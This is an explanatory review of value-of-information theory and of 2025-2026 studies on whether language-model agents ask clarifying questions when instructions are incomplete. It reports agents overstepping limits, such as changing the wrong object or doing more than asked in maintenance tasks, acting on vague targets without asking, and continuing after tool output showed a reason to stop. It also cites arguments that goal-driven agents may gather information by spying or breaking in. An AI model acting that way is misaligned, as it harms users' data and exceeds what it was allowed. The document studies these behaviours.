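# Information-seeking by language-model agents: what studies have observed and what it shows

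## What information is worth to an agent, and what theory predicts

A language-model agent is a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that carries out a task by using tools in a loop. For example, a user might tell it to move a company's customer records to a new database. The model writes a command, a tool runs it, the result goes back into the model's input, and the model writes the next command, until it declares the job finished or runs out of its allowance. The software that supplies the model's prompt, tools and memory is called the harness, or "scaffold" in some papers. The harness limits what the agent can find out, since the agent can't search without a search tool or ask the user a question without a channel back to the user.

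Instructions rarely contain everything an agent needs. For example, they may omit which of two date formats a new database requires. The agent can ask the user, search the documentation, run a test on a copy of a few records, or explore, which means trying an unfamiliar option partly to see what happens. Each approach has drawbacks. A question interrupts a person and may leave the task idle for hours. A search takes computing time and sometimes incurs a fee. A test can alter the thing it tests, and exploration uses up attempts that could have gone to a method already known to work (the explore-exploit trade-off).

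Decision theory states precisely when information is worth what an agent gives up to get it. The theory describes an ideal agent, which a language model may not be, but it provides a fixed standard against which to compare what language models do.

### The value-of-information theorem

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on a lot of evidence to one based on a little. In his example, a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that a champion jockey will ride it, and another given that fact and many others about the race. On the theory Ayer was attacking, both figures are correct, yet nobody who had the second would bet on the first. The statistician I. J. Good answered him in a short note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967). *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that the logician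 Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931 and that L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954. Ramsey had the idea before any of them, in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*, a note from the 1920s that was published in 1990.

Good's agent must pick one act from a menu without knowing the true state of the world. It assigns a probability to each state and a utility, a number for how good the outcome would be, to each pairing of act and state. The expected utility of an act *a*, written EU(*a*), is the average of its utilities weighted by the probabilities. Before choosing, the agent can make an observation with possible results *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after the observation instead of before it, leaving out what the observation costs:

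V = Σₖ P(*e*ₖ) · maxₐ EU(*a* | *e*ₖ) − maxₐ EU(*a*)

In the first term, the agent sees the result and picks the best act for it, and we average over the results it might see. In the second term, it picks the single act that looks best now. The theorem is that V is never negative, so free information never lowers expected utility for an agent that maximises it.

The proof starts from the fact that an act's current expected utility equals the average of its expected utilities over the possible results. An agent that looked at the result and ignored it would therefore do as well, on average, as one that never looked. An agent that picks the best act for each result does at least as well as that. In mathematical terms, the average of the maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The two are equal when a single act is best whatever the result, and the information then has no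 value.

Good's note concerned free evidence. A year earlier, in "Information Value Theory" (1966), the decision analyst Ronald Howard had considered information that must be bought. He asked how much a firm bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant who could reveal the lowest competing bid. The most the firm should pay is the same difference V.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent must choose between two settings, A and B, and believes A is right with probability 0.7. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one is worth nothing. If the agent acts now, it should choose A, which has an expected value of 70.

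A perfectly reliable answer would let the agent choose correctly every time and collect 100, so the answer is worth 30. Suppose instead that a check is right 80% of the time, whichever setting is correct. In 24 cases out of 100, the true setting is B and the check indicates B, which corrects the agent's choice. In 14 cases, the true setting is A but the check indicates B, so the agent abandons the right choice. Following the check therefore gains 24 and loses 14, for a value of 10.

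Following a check that is right 60% of the time would correct the agent's choice in 18 cases and make it wrong in 28, so the agent does better to ignore the check. Even when the check indicates B, the probability of B is only about 0.39, so A is still the better choice. The check provides evidence about the settings, but it is worth nothing to this agent because it could never change the decision.

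| What the agent can learn | Best plan | Expected payoff | Value of information | Net value at a price of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Choose A | 70 | | |
| The correct setting | Choose whichever is right | 100 | 30 | 15 |
| A check that is right 80% of the time | Follow the check | 80 | 10 | −5 |
| A check that is right 60% of the time | Choose A regardless | 70 | 0 | −15 |

If every source costs 15, the agent should buy only the perfect answer. The value of each source depends on the stakes as well as the odds. If a wrong choice destroyed data and counted as −400 instead of zero, the difference in payoff between a right and a wrong choice would be five times as large, and the values would grow in proportion. The perfect answer would be worth 150 and the better check 50, while the weaker check would still be worth nothing.

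### What the theorem assumes

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Skyrms lists several of the proof's assumptions. One is that observing doesn't change the world or the available acts. He illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and assures Abbott that it is dry because he lit it to make sure. An agent would make the same mistake if it ran a migration script on the live database to see whether the script is safe.

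The proof also requires the agent to be certain that it will revise its probabilities in line with what it observes, and then choose the act that is best by the revised probabilities. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who revises correctly but then picks the worst act available, and so has no reason to want evidence. The assumption is demanding for language models. The value of information depends partly on who receives it, so a search that finds the right document is wasted if the model then fails to act on it, though the same search could be well worth doing for a model that reads better.

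The agent doesn't need to be certain of the evidence. User replies and web pages usually make something more probable without settling it, and Graves, in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (1989, online since 2022), extended Good's result to such cases. On Skyrms's analysis, the agent must still regard the coming change in its probabilities as a legitimate way of learning. Someone who expects to be brainwashed has no such reason to welcome the experience, and neither does an agent that expects a web page to manipulate it.

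Good's theorem also fails under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what the act would be evidence for. Good worked within Savage's version of decision theory, which separates acts from the states they cannot influence. Skyrms's example is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which an experimenter has put a million dollars into a closed box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone and leave a visible thousand dollars on the table. An agent that follows evidential decision theory will presumably refuse a free look inside the box, because it would then take the thousand dollars as well whatever it saw, and doing so is evidence that the box is empty.

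The essay *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* adds cases that do not depend on the evidential theory. In one, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography sensibly declines to learn the villain's name first, because knowing it would spoil the novel. In another, a psychologist has put a dollar into whichever of two boxes she thinks you would pick without any evidence. If you get no evidence, you can expect to win the dollar. If you see a note that names the right box with 90% reliability, you would follow it, and your expectation would drop to 90 cents. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also does not extend to agents whose probabilities are imprecise (ranges instead of single numbers) under the plausible decision rules for such agents.

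The standard Bayesian reply, as the philosopher Wheeler describes it, is that purported exceptions hide a downside of learning, and that making it explicit turns the problem into an ordinary trade-off. This seems right for the novel but less convincing for the two boxes, whose contents stay the same whether or not you read the note. In the everyday work that people give agents, however, such predictors hardly ever appear, while side effects and the misuse of results are very common.

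### A yardstick: net value

The net value of information is the value of an observation minus its cost. An ideal agent seeks information while this net value is positive, then stops and acts. An agent under-explores when it stops or commits while a further observation is still worth more than it costs. It over-queries when it asks, searches or tests even though the answer is worth less than it costs. In the example, an agent that declines the perfect answer at 15 under-explores, and an agent that pays 15 for either of the two checks over-queries.

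In the special case where gathering information has no drawback for an agent, it may never stop. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep counting and testing them, with each check adding less certainty than the last. It continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. The agent is making no mistake by the standard of expected utility. We can call its behaviour excessive only if we count a drawback that its goal leaves out.

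The value of an observation has to include the value of any later observations that it makes worthwhile. Suppose the 80% check costs 11, the agent can repeat it, and the errors are independent. Taken alone, the check is worth 10, which is less than it costs. But if the first check indicates B, the probability of B is only about 0.63, and a second check is worth nearly 17. An agent that checks once, and checks again only if the first result indicates B, can expect a payoff of about 86.4 at an average cost of about 15.2. The net payoff is about 71.2, slightly more than the 70 from acting at once. If a study scores each query in isolation, good planning can therefore look like over-querying.

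In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a simple version of the sequential problem, known as Pandora's Box. Pandora faces several closed boxes with uncertain contents, pays to open any of them, and keeps the best thing she finds. Each box has a reservation price, the value already in hand at which the expected gain from opening the box equals the cost. If a box holds 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing, and opening it costs 10, its reservation price is 75, so Pandora should open it if her best find so far is worth 70 but not if it is worth 80. The optimal policy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best find exceeds the reservation price of every unopened box.

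*Pandora's AI Model Routing Box* (Fisch, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) applies this rule to choosing which of several language models should answer a question. The router always has a rough estimate of how well each model will do, and it can use more resources to get a better one. For mathematics problems, the better estimate came from reading the first 20 tokens (word fragments) of a model's reasoning. This took about 5.8 times the resources of the rough estimate and reduced the mean squared error from 0.154 to 0.096. The router matched the quality of a system that always obtained the better estimate, while obtaining it far less often.

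That is good evidence that software can follow the net-value rule and benefit from it. But Fisch and colleagues wrote the rule into the router, so their result doesn't show that language models follow it unprompted. Experiments are needed to show whether agents respond to prices at all. It is also unreasonable to expect an agent to be exactly optimal. An agent can usually act on its best guess without seeking more information, just as Pandora may be allowed to take a box without opening it. Computing the optimal policy is then NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the number of boxes grows. Fisch and colleagues used an approximation.

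### What it takes to apply the yardstick

An observer can't conclude that an agent under-explored without knowing the agent's probabilities, what is at stake, and what the agent would have had to give up to make the observation. Most studies of language-model agents do not measure all three, and each can change the conclusion.

If the agent in the example gives A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.7, the perfect answer is worth only 10 to it, so by its own estimate it is right not to pay 15. But if agents this confident are right only 70% of the time, the agent is overconfident, and it fails to ask because its estimate is bad, not because it is indifferent to information. An experimenter who sees only that the agent did not ask cannot tell overconfidence from indifference. Better calibration (confidence that matches the rate of success) would fix overconfidence but not indifference.

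Costs are also awkward because the user, rather than the agent, usually spends the time and money. Fisch and colleagues treat the exchange rate between cost and accuracy as a characteristic of the user, not something that can be measured objectively from the task or the method. Ten questions about a wedding invitation may suit one person and infuriate another. Unless the instruction or the training conveys that rate, the agent has to guess it, and so does an experimenter who concludes that the agent queries too much.

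### Do most goals give an agent reason to acquire knowledge?

The theorem concerns one decision at a time. A broader claim, older than language-model agents, is that almost any goal will lead a capable agent to seek knowledge. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) gave an early form of this argument in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. These included drives to model their own operation, improve themselves and acquire resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added information to the list. His example is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It would benefit from chess books and tutors, so it has reason to get money. Systems like it will also seek information, which they may obtain by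 trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He expects agents to value many kinds of information because better information tends to produce better decisions. But he qualifies this heavily. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own, and an agent may prefer to have less knowledge if it takes time and effort to acquire, or space to store. His example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

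Good's theorem alone does not imply a drive to seek information. Under the theorem, free information is at least as good as none, so an agent can be completely indifferent to information that would not change any decision. The theorem limits the resources worth spending on a particular observation for a particular decision, but gives no reason to spend any on information in general. A standing motive also requires that the agent will face many future decisions, that it cannot yet tell which facts will matter to them, and that learning is easier now than it will be later. These conditions may well hold for the long-lived superintelligence that Bostrom mostly has in mind, but they hold much less clearly for an agent that works for twenty minutes on a spreadsheet and keeps no memory afterwards.

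The agent may also not maximise expected utility. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argued that capable systems will be pushed towards doing so. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel, and rivals can exploit such preferences to take its money. A system able to modify itself would therefore remove its own irrationalities, if doing so did not take too many resources. Bostrom is more sceptical, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having some incoherent beliefs and saves the effort of correcting them. In both accounts the pressure comes from exploitation or self-modification, whereas developers now produce language models by training them on text and then on examples and rewards. This training could instil good habits of inquiry, bad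 ones, or habits that are good only in situations resembling the training.

### Instrumental and intrinsic information-seeking

The discussion so far concerns instrumental information-seeking, in which an agent seeks information because it helps to reach some other goal. The net-value rule applies directly to this kind. In intrinsic information-seeking, an agent seeks information for its own sake, even when it cannot improve any decision. Skyrms and Bostrom both distinguish the two. Skyrms grants that knowledge may be an end in itself before he turns to its use in decisions, and Bostrom points out that the usual formal models assume that knowledge has no value for its own sake.

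The distinction is hard to observe. Suppose an agent pays 5 for the check that is right 60% of the time, which cannot improve its choice between A and B. The agent may have misjudged how reliable the check is, in which case this is instrumental seeking gone wrong. It may place some value on knowing, which the experimenter's payoff table left out. Or its training may have rewarded checking before acting so consistently that it checks everywhere, without estimating what the information is worth. Buying the perfect answer at 15 is ambiguous too, because an ideal agent and an agent with a fixed habit of asking would both do it. To separate a drive from a habit, an experimenter has to vary the value and the price of the information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes in response.

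## Do agents ask when an instruction leaves something out?

To vary the value of information, an experimenter has to know what the agent is missing, and the simplest way to know is to remove something from the instruction. Researchers choose a task that agents can complete, delete a detail from its instruction, and give the agent a tool for asking a simulated user questions. The simulated user is usually a second language model that has the missing detail. The researchers then compare how often the agent succeeds with the full instruction, with the shortened one, and with the shortened one plus the tool. A task is underspecified if its instruction lacks something the agent needs, and a question meant to obtain that information is a clarifying question.

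In one such task, the full instruction tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings from an attendance file and a list of salary rates, and to save the results in a spreadsheet with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The shortened version leaves out the calculation. Many people would guess it from the "Total Earnings" column, and an agent might too. Deleting part of an instruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent needs to ask about it.

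### Sorting gaps by their consequences

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, the source of the payroll example, let trial runs decide which gaps matter. The group, at the data company Scale AI, drew on three benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks: TheAgentCompany (office work at a simulated software firm), SWE-Bench Pro (repairs to real software) and MCP-Atlas (jobs that require several connected tools). A language model picked out details of the goal, constraints, inputs and context in each instruction, and deleted one or two of them. Agents then attempted each shortened task several times with nobody to ask. Pu and colleagues sorted the variants by how the attempts ended:

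- Outcome-critical: every attempt failed.
- Divergent: at least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended in different states.
- Benign: the attempts all ended in the same successful state, so the agent could reliably infer what was missing.

The researchers removed variants in which the deletion had created a different, complete task. For example, "find all users aged 18 to 34" may become "find all users", which leaves nothing to ask about. The final set has 285 variants, of which 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign.

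The sorting gives a rough measure of the value of information without requiring the agent's probabilities. An answer can decide whether the agent succeeds at the task if the gap is outcome-critical, but is worth almost nothing if the gap is benign. However, the measure holds only for the agent whose attempts were used to sort the gaps. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical variants without any clarification. GPT-5.2 solved none of them and all of the others, as the definitions require, which suggests that the variants were sorted using its attempts.

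### How often agents ask, and what they gain

The ask rate in the table below is the share of attempts in which the agent asked the simulated user at least one question. The last three columns show success on MCP-Atlas, meaning that at least one of three attempts passed.

| Model | Ask rate, MCP-Atlas | Ask rate, TheAgentCompany | Ask rate, SWE-Bench Pro | Success, full instruction | Success, detail removed | Success, detail removed, ask tool available |
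|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported | 100% | 47% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 11% | 87% | 39% | 71% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 87% | 81% | 100% | 42% | 74% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | 12% | 100% | 46% | 72% or 77% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% | 93% | 44% | 65% |

(Pu and colleagues report two different gains for Gemini 3 Pro. They also put GPT-5.2's ask rate on TheAgentCompany at 73% when they compare prompting methods.)

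Getting answers clearly helped on MCP-Atlas. With the tool, Opus 4.5 recovered a little over half of the performance it had lost, and its success rate on the outcome-critical variants rose from 14% to 70%. Part of the remaining shortfall seems to come from how agents asked. A language model that reviewed the exchanges found that agents often combined several questions into one. It judged that they had asked too little in 26% of the attempts that included a question, and in 48% of such attempts that failed.

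GPT-5.2 asked in nearly every attempt on MCP-Atlas. A fifth of the variants there are benign, so it must have asked in most attempts on those too, where the answer would have helped little. Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite problem on SWE-Bench Pro, where it asked in only 11% of attempts. On the outcome-critical variants, it solved 96% of the tasks with the full instruction, 45% with the shortened one, and 48% when it could ask. The missing details evidently mattered a lot, so by the standard of net value this looks like under-exploration, unless asking the user has serious drawbacks.

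GPT-5.2's success on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 69% to 91% with the ask tool, slightly above the 88% it reached with the full instruction. If its own failures determined which variants counted as outcome-critical, this gain probably overstates what the questions contributed, because some of those failures were probably bad luck and a second round of attempts would have gone better even without a user to ask.

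To compare agents that ask different amounts, Pu and colleagues divide the gain in success rate by the number of questions. Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 percentage points on MCP-Atlas with 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 gained the same 32 points but used more than twice as many questions, for 0.07 points per question. The score is useful for comparing agents with equal gains but misleading when gains differ, because an agent can score well by asking only when the need is obvious. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of all, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where it asked in 18% of attempts and gained only 4.8 points. The score also averages over past questions, so it doesn't settle whether the next one is worth asking under the net-value rule.

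### Does the agent consider the user's time?

An agent that follows the net-value rule should ask fewer questions when the user's time is worth more, and drop the least useful ones first. Pu and colleagues tested this with Sonnet 4.5 on MCP-Atlas by adding a note about the user to the agent's prompt. One note described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, and another described an executive busy with high-stakes work. Over 300 attempts, the agent asked the supervisor 266 questions and the executive 124. Without a note, it asked 186.

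The agent asked 124 questions when it had access to the executive and 142 more when it had access to the supervisor, but the additional questions were less productive. Pu and colleagues measured progress as the share of intermediate checks that the agent passed. Access to the executive raised this share by 16.7 points, or about 0.13 points per question. Access to the supervisor raised it by 25.6 points, so the additional questions added about 0.06 points each. The agent also asked more when the gap was more serious. It averaged 0.99 questions per attempt with the supervisor and an outcome-critical gap, and 0.22 with the executive and a benign gap. The other combinations fell in between.

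This behavior could come from an agent that weighed the value of each answer against the user's time, or from one that simply followed instructions. The supervisor's note ended with "Do not guess." The executive's note included instructions to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. The notes therefore changed both how much a question would burden the user and how the agent was supposed to respond to that burden. A cleaner experiment would state only the burden and leave the agent to decide when to ask. Still, the agent had to judge which gaps were minor, and the results suggest that it could do so to some extent.

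### Raising the stakes

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, examined how the stakes affect agents doing routine software and server maintenance, where a wrong guess can delete the wrong data. They wrote 69 tasks, such as removing stale branches (disused side versions of a project's code), and 32 versions of the instruction for each. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified its target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared or live one. Within each task, the environment and the correct action stayed the same.

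After each run, a program compared the environment with its earlier state to see what the agent had done. If the agent had taken no action, a language model classified its final message as a question, a refusal or a deferral. In a deferral, the agent only analysed the problem, described a plan or rehearsed the command, without doing the job or handing it back to the user. A human annotator checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 85.

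| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Deferred | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 10.4% | 27.9% |
| Codex with Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 18.6% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode with Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 25.7% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 46.3% |

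An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Ji and colleagues report that agents overstepped in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. The table gives the share of all runs, which is lower but still high for this kind of work. Agents refused in 2.5% of runs or fewer.

Ji and colleagues found that agents went wrong mainly when the instruction was vague about the target. When the instruction named a unique target, agents made the right change and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. When the target was vaguest, that figure fell to 8.6%. Agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but even at the vaguest level they acted in 36% to 81% of runs, depending on the harness and model. An answer naming the target would have been very useful in those runs. However, the agents ran in a fully autonomous mode, with confirmation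 of individual actions switched off, so they might reasonably have doubted that anyone was there to reply.

The stakes had little effect on how often the agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the instruction placed the operation on a contained system and in 64.0% when it placed the operation on a shared or live one. An ideal agent would have asked more in the second case, where a mistake would do more harm. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target gives the agent an obvious question to ask (which branch?), whereas a dangerous setting is alarming but raises no specific question. If they are right, these agents ask when they can see a question, and the harm a mistake could do has little influence. The evidence is limited because only the wording of the instruction conveyed the stakes, and it did so at just two levels.

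The same model also behaved differently in different harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex and in 10.5% in OpenCode, where it deferred more often. Ji and colleagues suspect the reason is that Codex presents asking as an explicit option, but they did not test this. The answers were equally valuable in both harnesses, so an ask rate on its own can't measure how strongly a model is disposed to seek information.

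### Noticing that something is missing

The gaps discussed so far were in the instruction, where an agent might notice them before starting work. In ordinary work, many gaps appear only later. For example, a request to count "quick" pit stops in a motor-racing database seems clear until the agent finds that neither the database nor its documentation defines "quick".

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks built around gaps of this kind, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Trained annotators planted three to five gaps, called "blockers", in each task. These are missing values, ambiguous requests or contradictory statements, and the agent must resolve all of them to complete the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of each database task and ask questions, but couldn't access the database, it identified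 only 11% of the blockers, compared with 61% when it had access. In these tasks, an agent has to gather some information before it can tell that it needs more.

The benchmark penalises both missed and needless questions. Recall, R, is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Precision, P, is the share of its questions that concern a blocker. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

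Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent that resolves four of five blockers has a recall of 80%. If it asked 50 questions and only four addressed a blocker, its precision is 8% and its Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is 14.5%. Ask-F1 is low unless both precision and recall are high, so an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

The four models that Trinh and colleagues tested solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks when given all the information, but only 5.3% (GPT-5.3-Codex) to 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.6) when they had to ask for what was missing. Opus 4.6 also did best on the software tasks with the ask tool, solving 9.4%, compared with 69.1% when it had full information. Trinh and colleagues' own summary gives the best results with the ask tool as 38% and 12%, respectively. The drops are partly due to the study's design. An agent with a 0.8 probability of resolving each of four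 blockers would resolve all four only 41% of the time, so even a fairly good questioner would fail most tasks on a single attempt.

Recall and precision are more informative. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 resolved 22.7% of the blockers (recall), and only 54.3% of its questions concerned one (precision). Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59.2%, but nearly two-thirds of its questions did not concern a blocker. The same agent can therefore ask both too little and too much, overlooking gaps that matter while asking about things that don't. Making agents ask more questions, or fewer, would fix only one of these problems.

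A GPT model asked little here, while GPT-5.2 asked almost every time in Pu and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured asking differently. A single question is enough to count towards an ask rate, whereas recall counts every gap. The studies also used different models and put the gaps in different places. GPT-5.2 could find most of its gaps by reading the instruction carefully.

Ask-F1 is limited as a measure because it gives precision and recall equal weight whatever is at stake. Failing to ask a question counts the same whether it leads to a wiped database or a misnamed column. The score reflects whether an agent's questions address the missing information, but not whether they were worth asking.

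### Choosing the right question

An agent that has noticed a gap must still work out what to ask. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests this skill alone, using puzzles that lack exactly one fact. The model sees a list of possible questions and has to pick one whose answer would let it solve the puzzle. In a simple case, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the puzzle asks how many she has left. Asking how many she had at the start is sufficient, but asking how many she ate is useless because the puzzle already gives that number.

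Li and colleagues gave models puzzles with missing information and had them choose a question whose answer would settle the whole problem, so the choice could be scored objectively. The puzzles covered school mathematics, logic, and planning how to rearrange stacked blocks. The models, which included GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, chose correctly more than 80% of the time in mathematics but less than half the time in logic and planning. They still did far better than chance in planning, where random guessing would take 18.5 tries on average to find a right question. But they often failed to choose a right question for problems they could solve when given every fact. In the planning puzzles, they also rarely chose "not sure" when it was offered.

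These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the accuracies are out of date, but the distinction between skills still matters for interpreting later results. An agent that asks a useless question may have recognised that something was missing. In that case, its low score reflects poor reasoning about what would help and isn't evidence that the agent is indifferent to information.

### When the answer arrives

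The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done on a wrong assumption. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express this as an upper limit. Let C(*t*) be the share of the agent's first *t* actions that depend on the missing detail. If those actions can't be undone, then:

V(*t*) ≤ V(0) · (1 − C(*t*))

V(*t*) is the value of getting the detail after *t* actions. A missing goal affects almost everything from the start, so the value of learning it should fall quickly. A missing input, such as which file to read, affects only the steps that use it.

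To measure the effect, they took 84 of Pu and colleagues' variants, disabled the ask tool, and supplied the missing detail at a chosen moment. They set that moment as a percentage of the average number of actions the model needed with the full instruction. The table shows the share of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
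|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal at the 10% mark was nearly as good as having it from the start, but learning it late did not help. The tasks take 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% mark comes after only the first action or two. On SWE-Bench Pro, learning the goal at the 90% mark still added 25 points, perhaps because an agent can rewrite code more easily than it can reverse a series of completed operations. On TheAgentCompany, success was so low in all conditions that timing made no clear difference.

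Gulati and colleagues' detailed results mostly contradict the statement in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. On SWE-Bench Pro, late answers about goals, inputs and constraints all beat no answer. On MCP-Atlas, the only sizeable loss outside a group of five cases is the fall from 33% to 25% for answers about inputs at the 90% mark. Each row covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, and the figures for goals on SWE-Bench Pro rise and fall in a way that suggests considerable noise. It is safer to conclude that early answers are usually better, and that how much better depends on the task and the kind of detail.

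In a further 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could ask when they liked. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Sonnet 4.5 asked at 50%. Gulati and colleagues conclude that both asked too late about goals. That is plausible, but they base it on timing curves pooled across benchmarks, and TheAgentCompany contributed little to those curves. The agents also faced no penalty for asking. An agent that is penalized for asking may have good reason to wait, since a few minutes of work can reveal the answer or a better question.

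### Tasks with nothing missing

A fair test of how well agents judge when to ask must include some complete tasks, because if every task has a gap, an agent that always asks will never ask needlessly. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore leaves half of the tasks complete in shopping and household simulations, so that both needless questions and failures to ask count as errors.

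*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should carry out the first task in each pair but not the second, which differs by a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, such as a missing parameter, an ambiguous action or two conflicting records. On the second task, the agent should refuse or ask for clarification, and both count as abstaining. The agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%.

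The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks that called for action and abstained correctly in 59.1% of those that did not. Gemini 3 Flash favoured action the most, acting correctly in 91.7% of the first group and abstaining correctly in 43.6% of the second. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at abstaining (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). The pairs most similar to the other experiments described here were those with a missing parameter, where the top score was 69.4%, and those with an ambiguous action, where it was 53.3%.

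Agents were no more careful when a task would change the environment. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of those tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that only called for a report. This agrees with Ji and colleagues' finding on contained and live systems, and it comes from a larger and more varied group of models. An agent that weighed the value of an answer before deciding whether to ask would hesitate more before an irreversible step, so the two results together are evidence against the idea that current agents do this.

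Many failures occurred after the agent already had the relevant information. In some tasks, the reason to stop appears only while the agent is working. In 74% of the failures on these tasks, the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output and continued anyway. Asking more questions wouldn't prevent this kind of failure, which resembles that of Skyrms's compulsive loser. In other cases, the agent noticed the problem too late. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before they saw that the user's rebooking instructions contradicted each other.

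Liu and colleagues count refusals and questions together, so their scores can't show how often agents ask for more information. An agent that refuses an ambiguous job avoids a mistake but leaves the user's problem unsolved. A study of information-seeking needs to score the two responses separately.

### What the simulated user leaves out

The simulated users in these experiments are unusually good at answering questions. Pu and colleagues instructed theirs to compare the full instruction with the shortened one and provide the exact values that were missing. In Trinh and colleagues' benchmark, a question about a blocker returns a prepared answer that resolves it. The agents always get a correct answer without waiting. A real user may reply late, misremember the file name, or not have decided yet.

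This makes the measured gains closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what questions achieve in practice. Opus 4.5's gain of 31 points on MCP-Atlas would shrink if its user were sometimes wrong, just as the unreliable checks on settings A and B helped less than the perfect answer. In one respect, however, the simulation is harder on the agent than real life. Trinh and colleagues' simulated human replies "irrelevant question" to anything that doesn't match a planted gap, whereas a helpful colleague might guess what the agent meant and supply the missing fact.

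The tests represent the burden of asking a person even less realistically than they represent the person's answers. A question uses up a step but delays nobody, so judging agents by success rate alone favors those that ask about everything. Gain per question and precision correct for this only partly, because neither includes the burden of interrupting someone. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a full comparison of a question's value and burden to future work.

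Offering an ask tool can also prompt an agent to ask. Pu and colleagues' prompt included a warning that the task "may be missing critical information", an instruction to use the tool to ask for any missing details, and a mention of an automatic grader that would look for exact answers. An agent that asks after such a warning may only be following a suggestion. Gulati and colleagues offered an ask tool on a selection of the same office tasks and recorded much lower ask rates of 52% for GPT-5.2, 23% for Sonnet 4.5 and zero for Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 87%, 79% and 32% in Pu and colleagues' experiment. The two experiments used different mixtures of tasks, so the warning may not explain the whole difference. Still, such a large difference for the same three models makes any single ask rate a poor guide to how a model will behave elsewhere. Labels based on these rates are also unreliable,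 since Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an over-clarifier for asking in about half of their sessions, although every task in those sessions lacked something.

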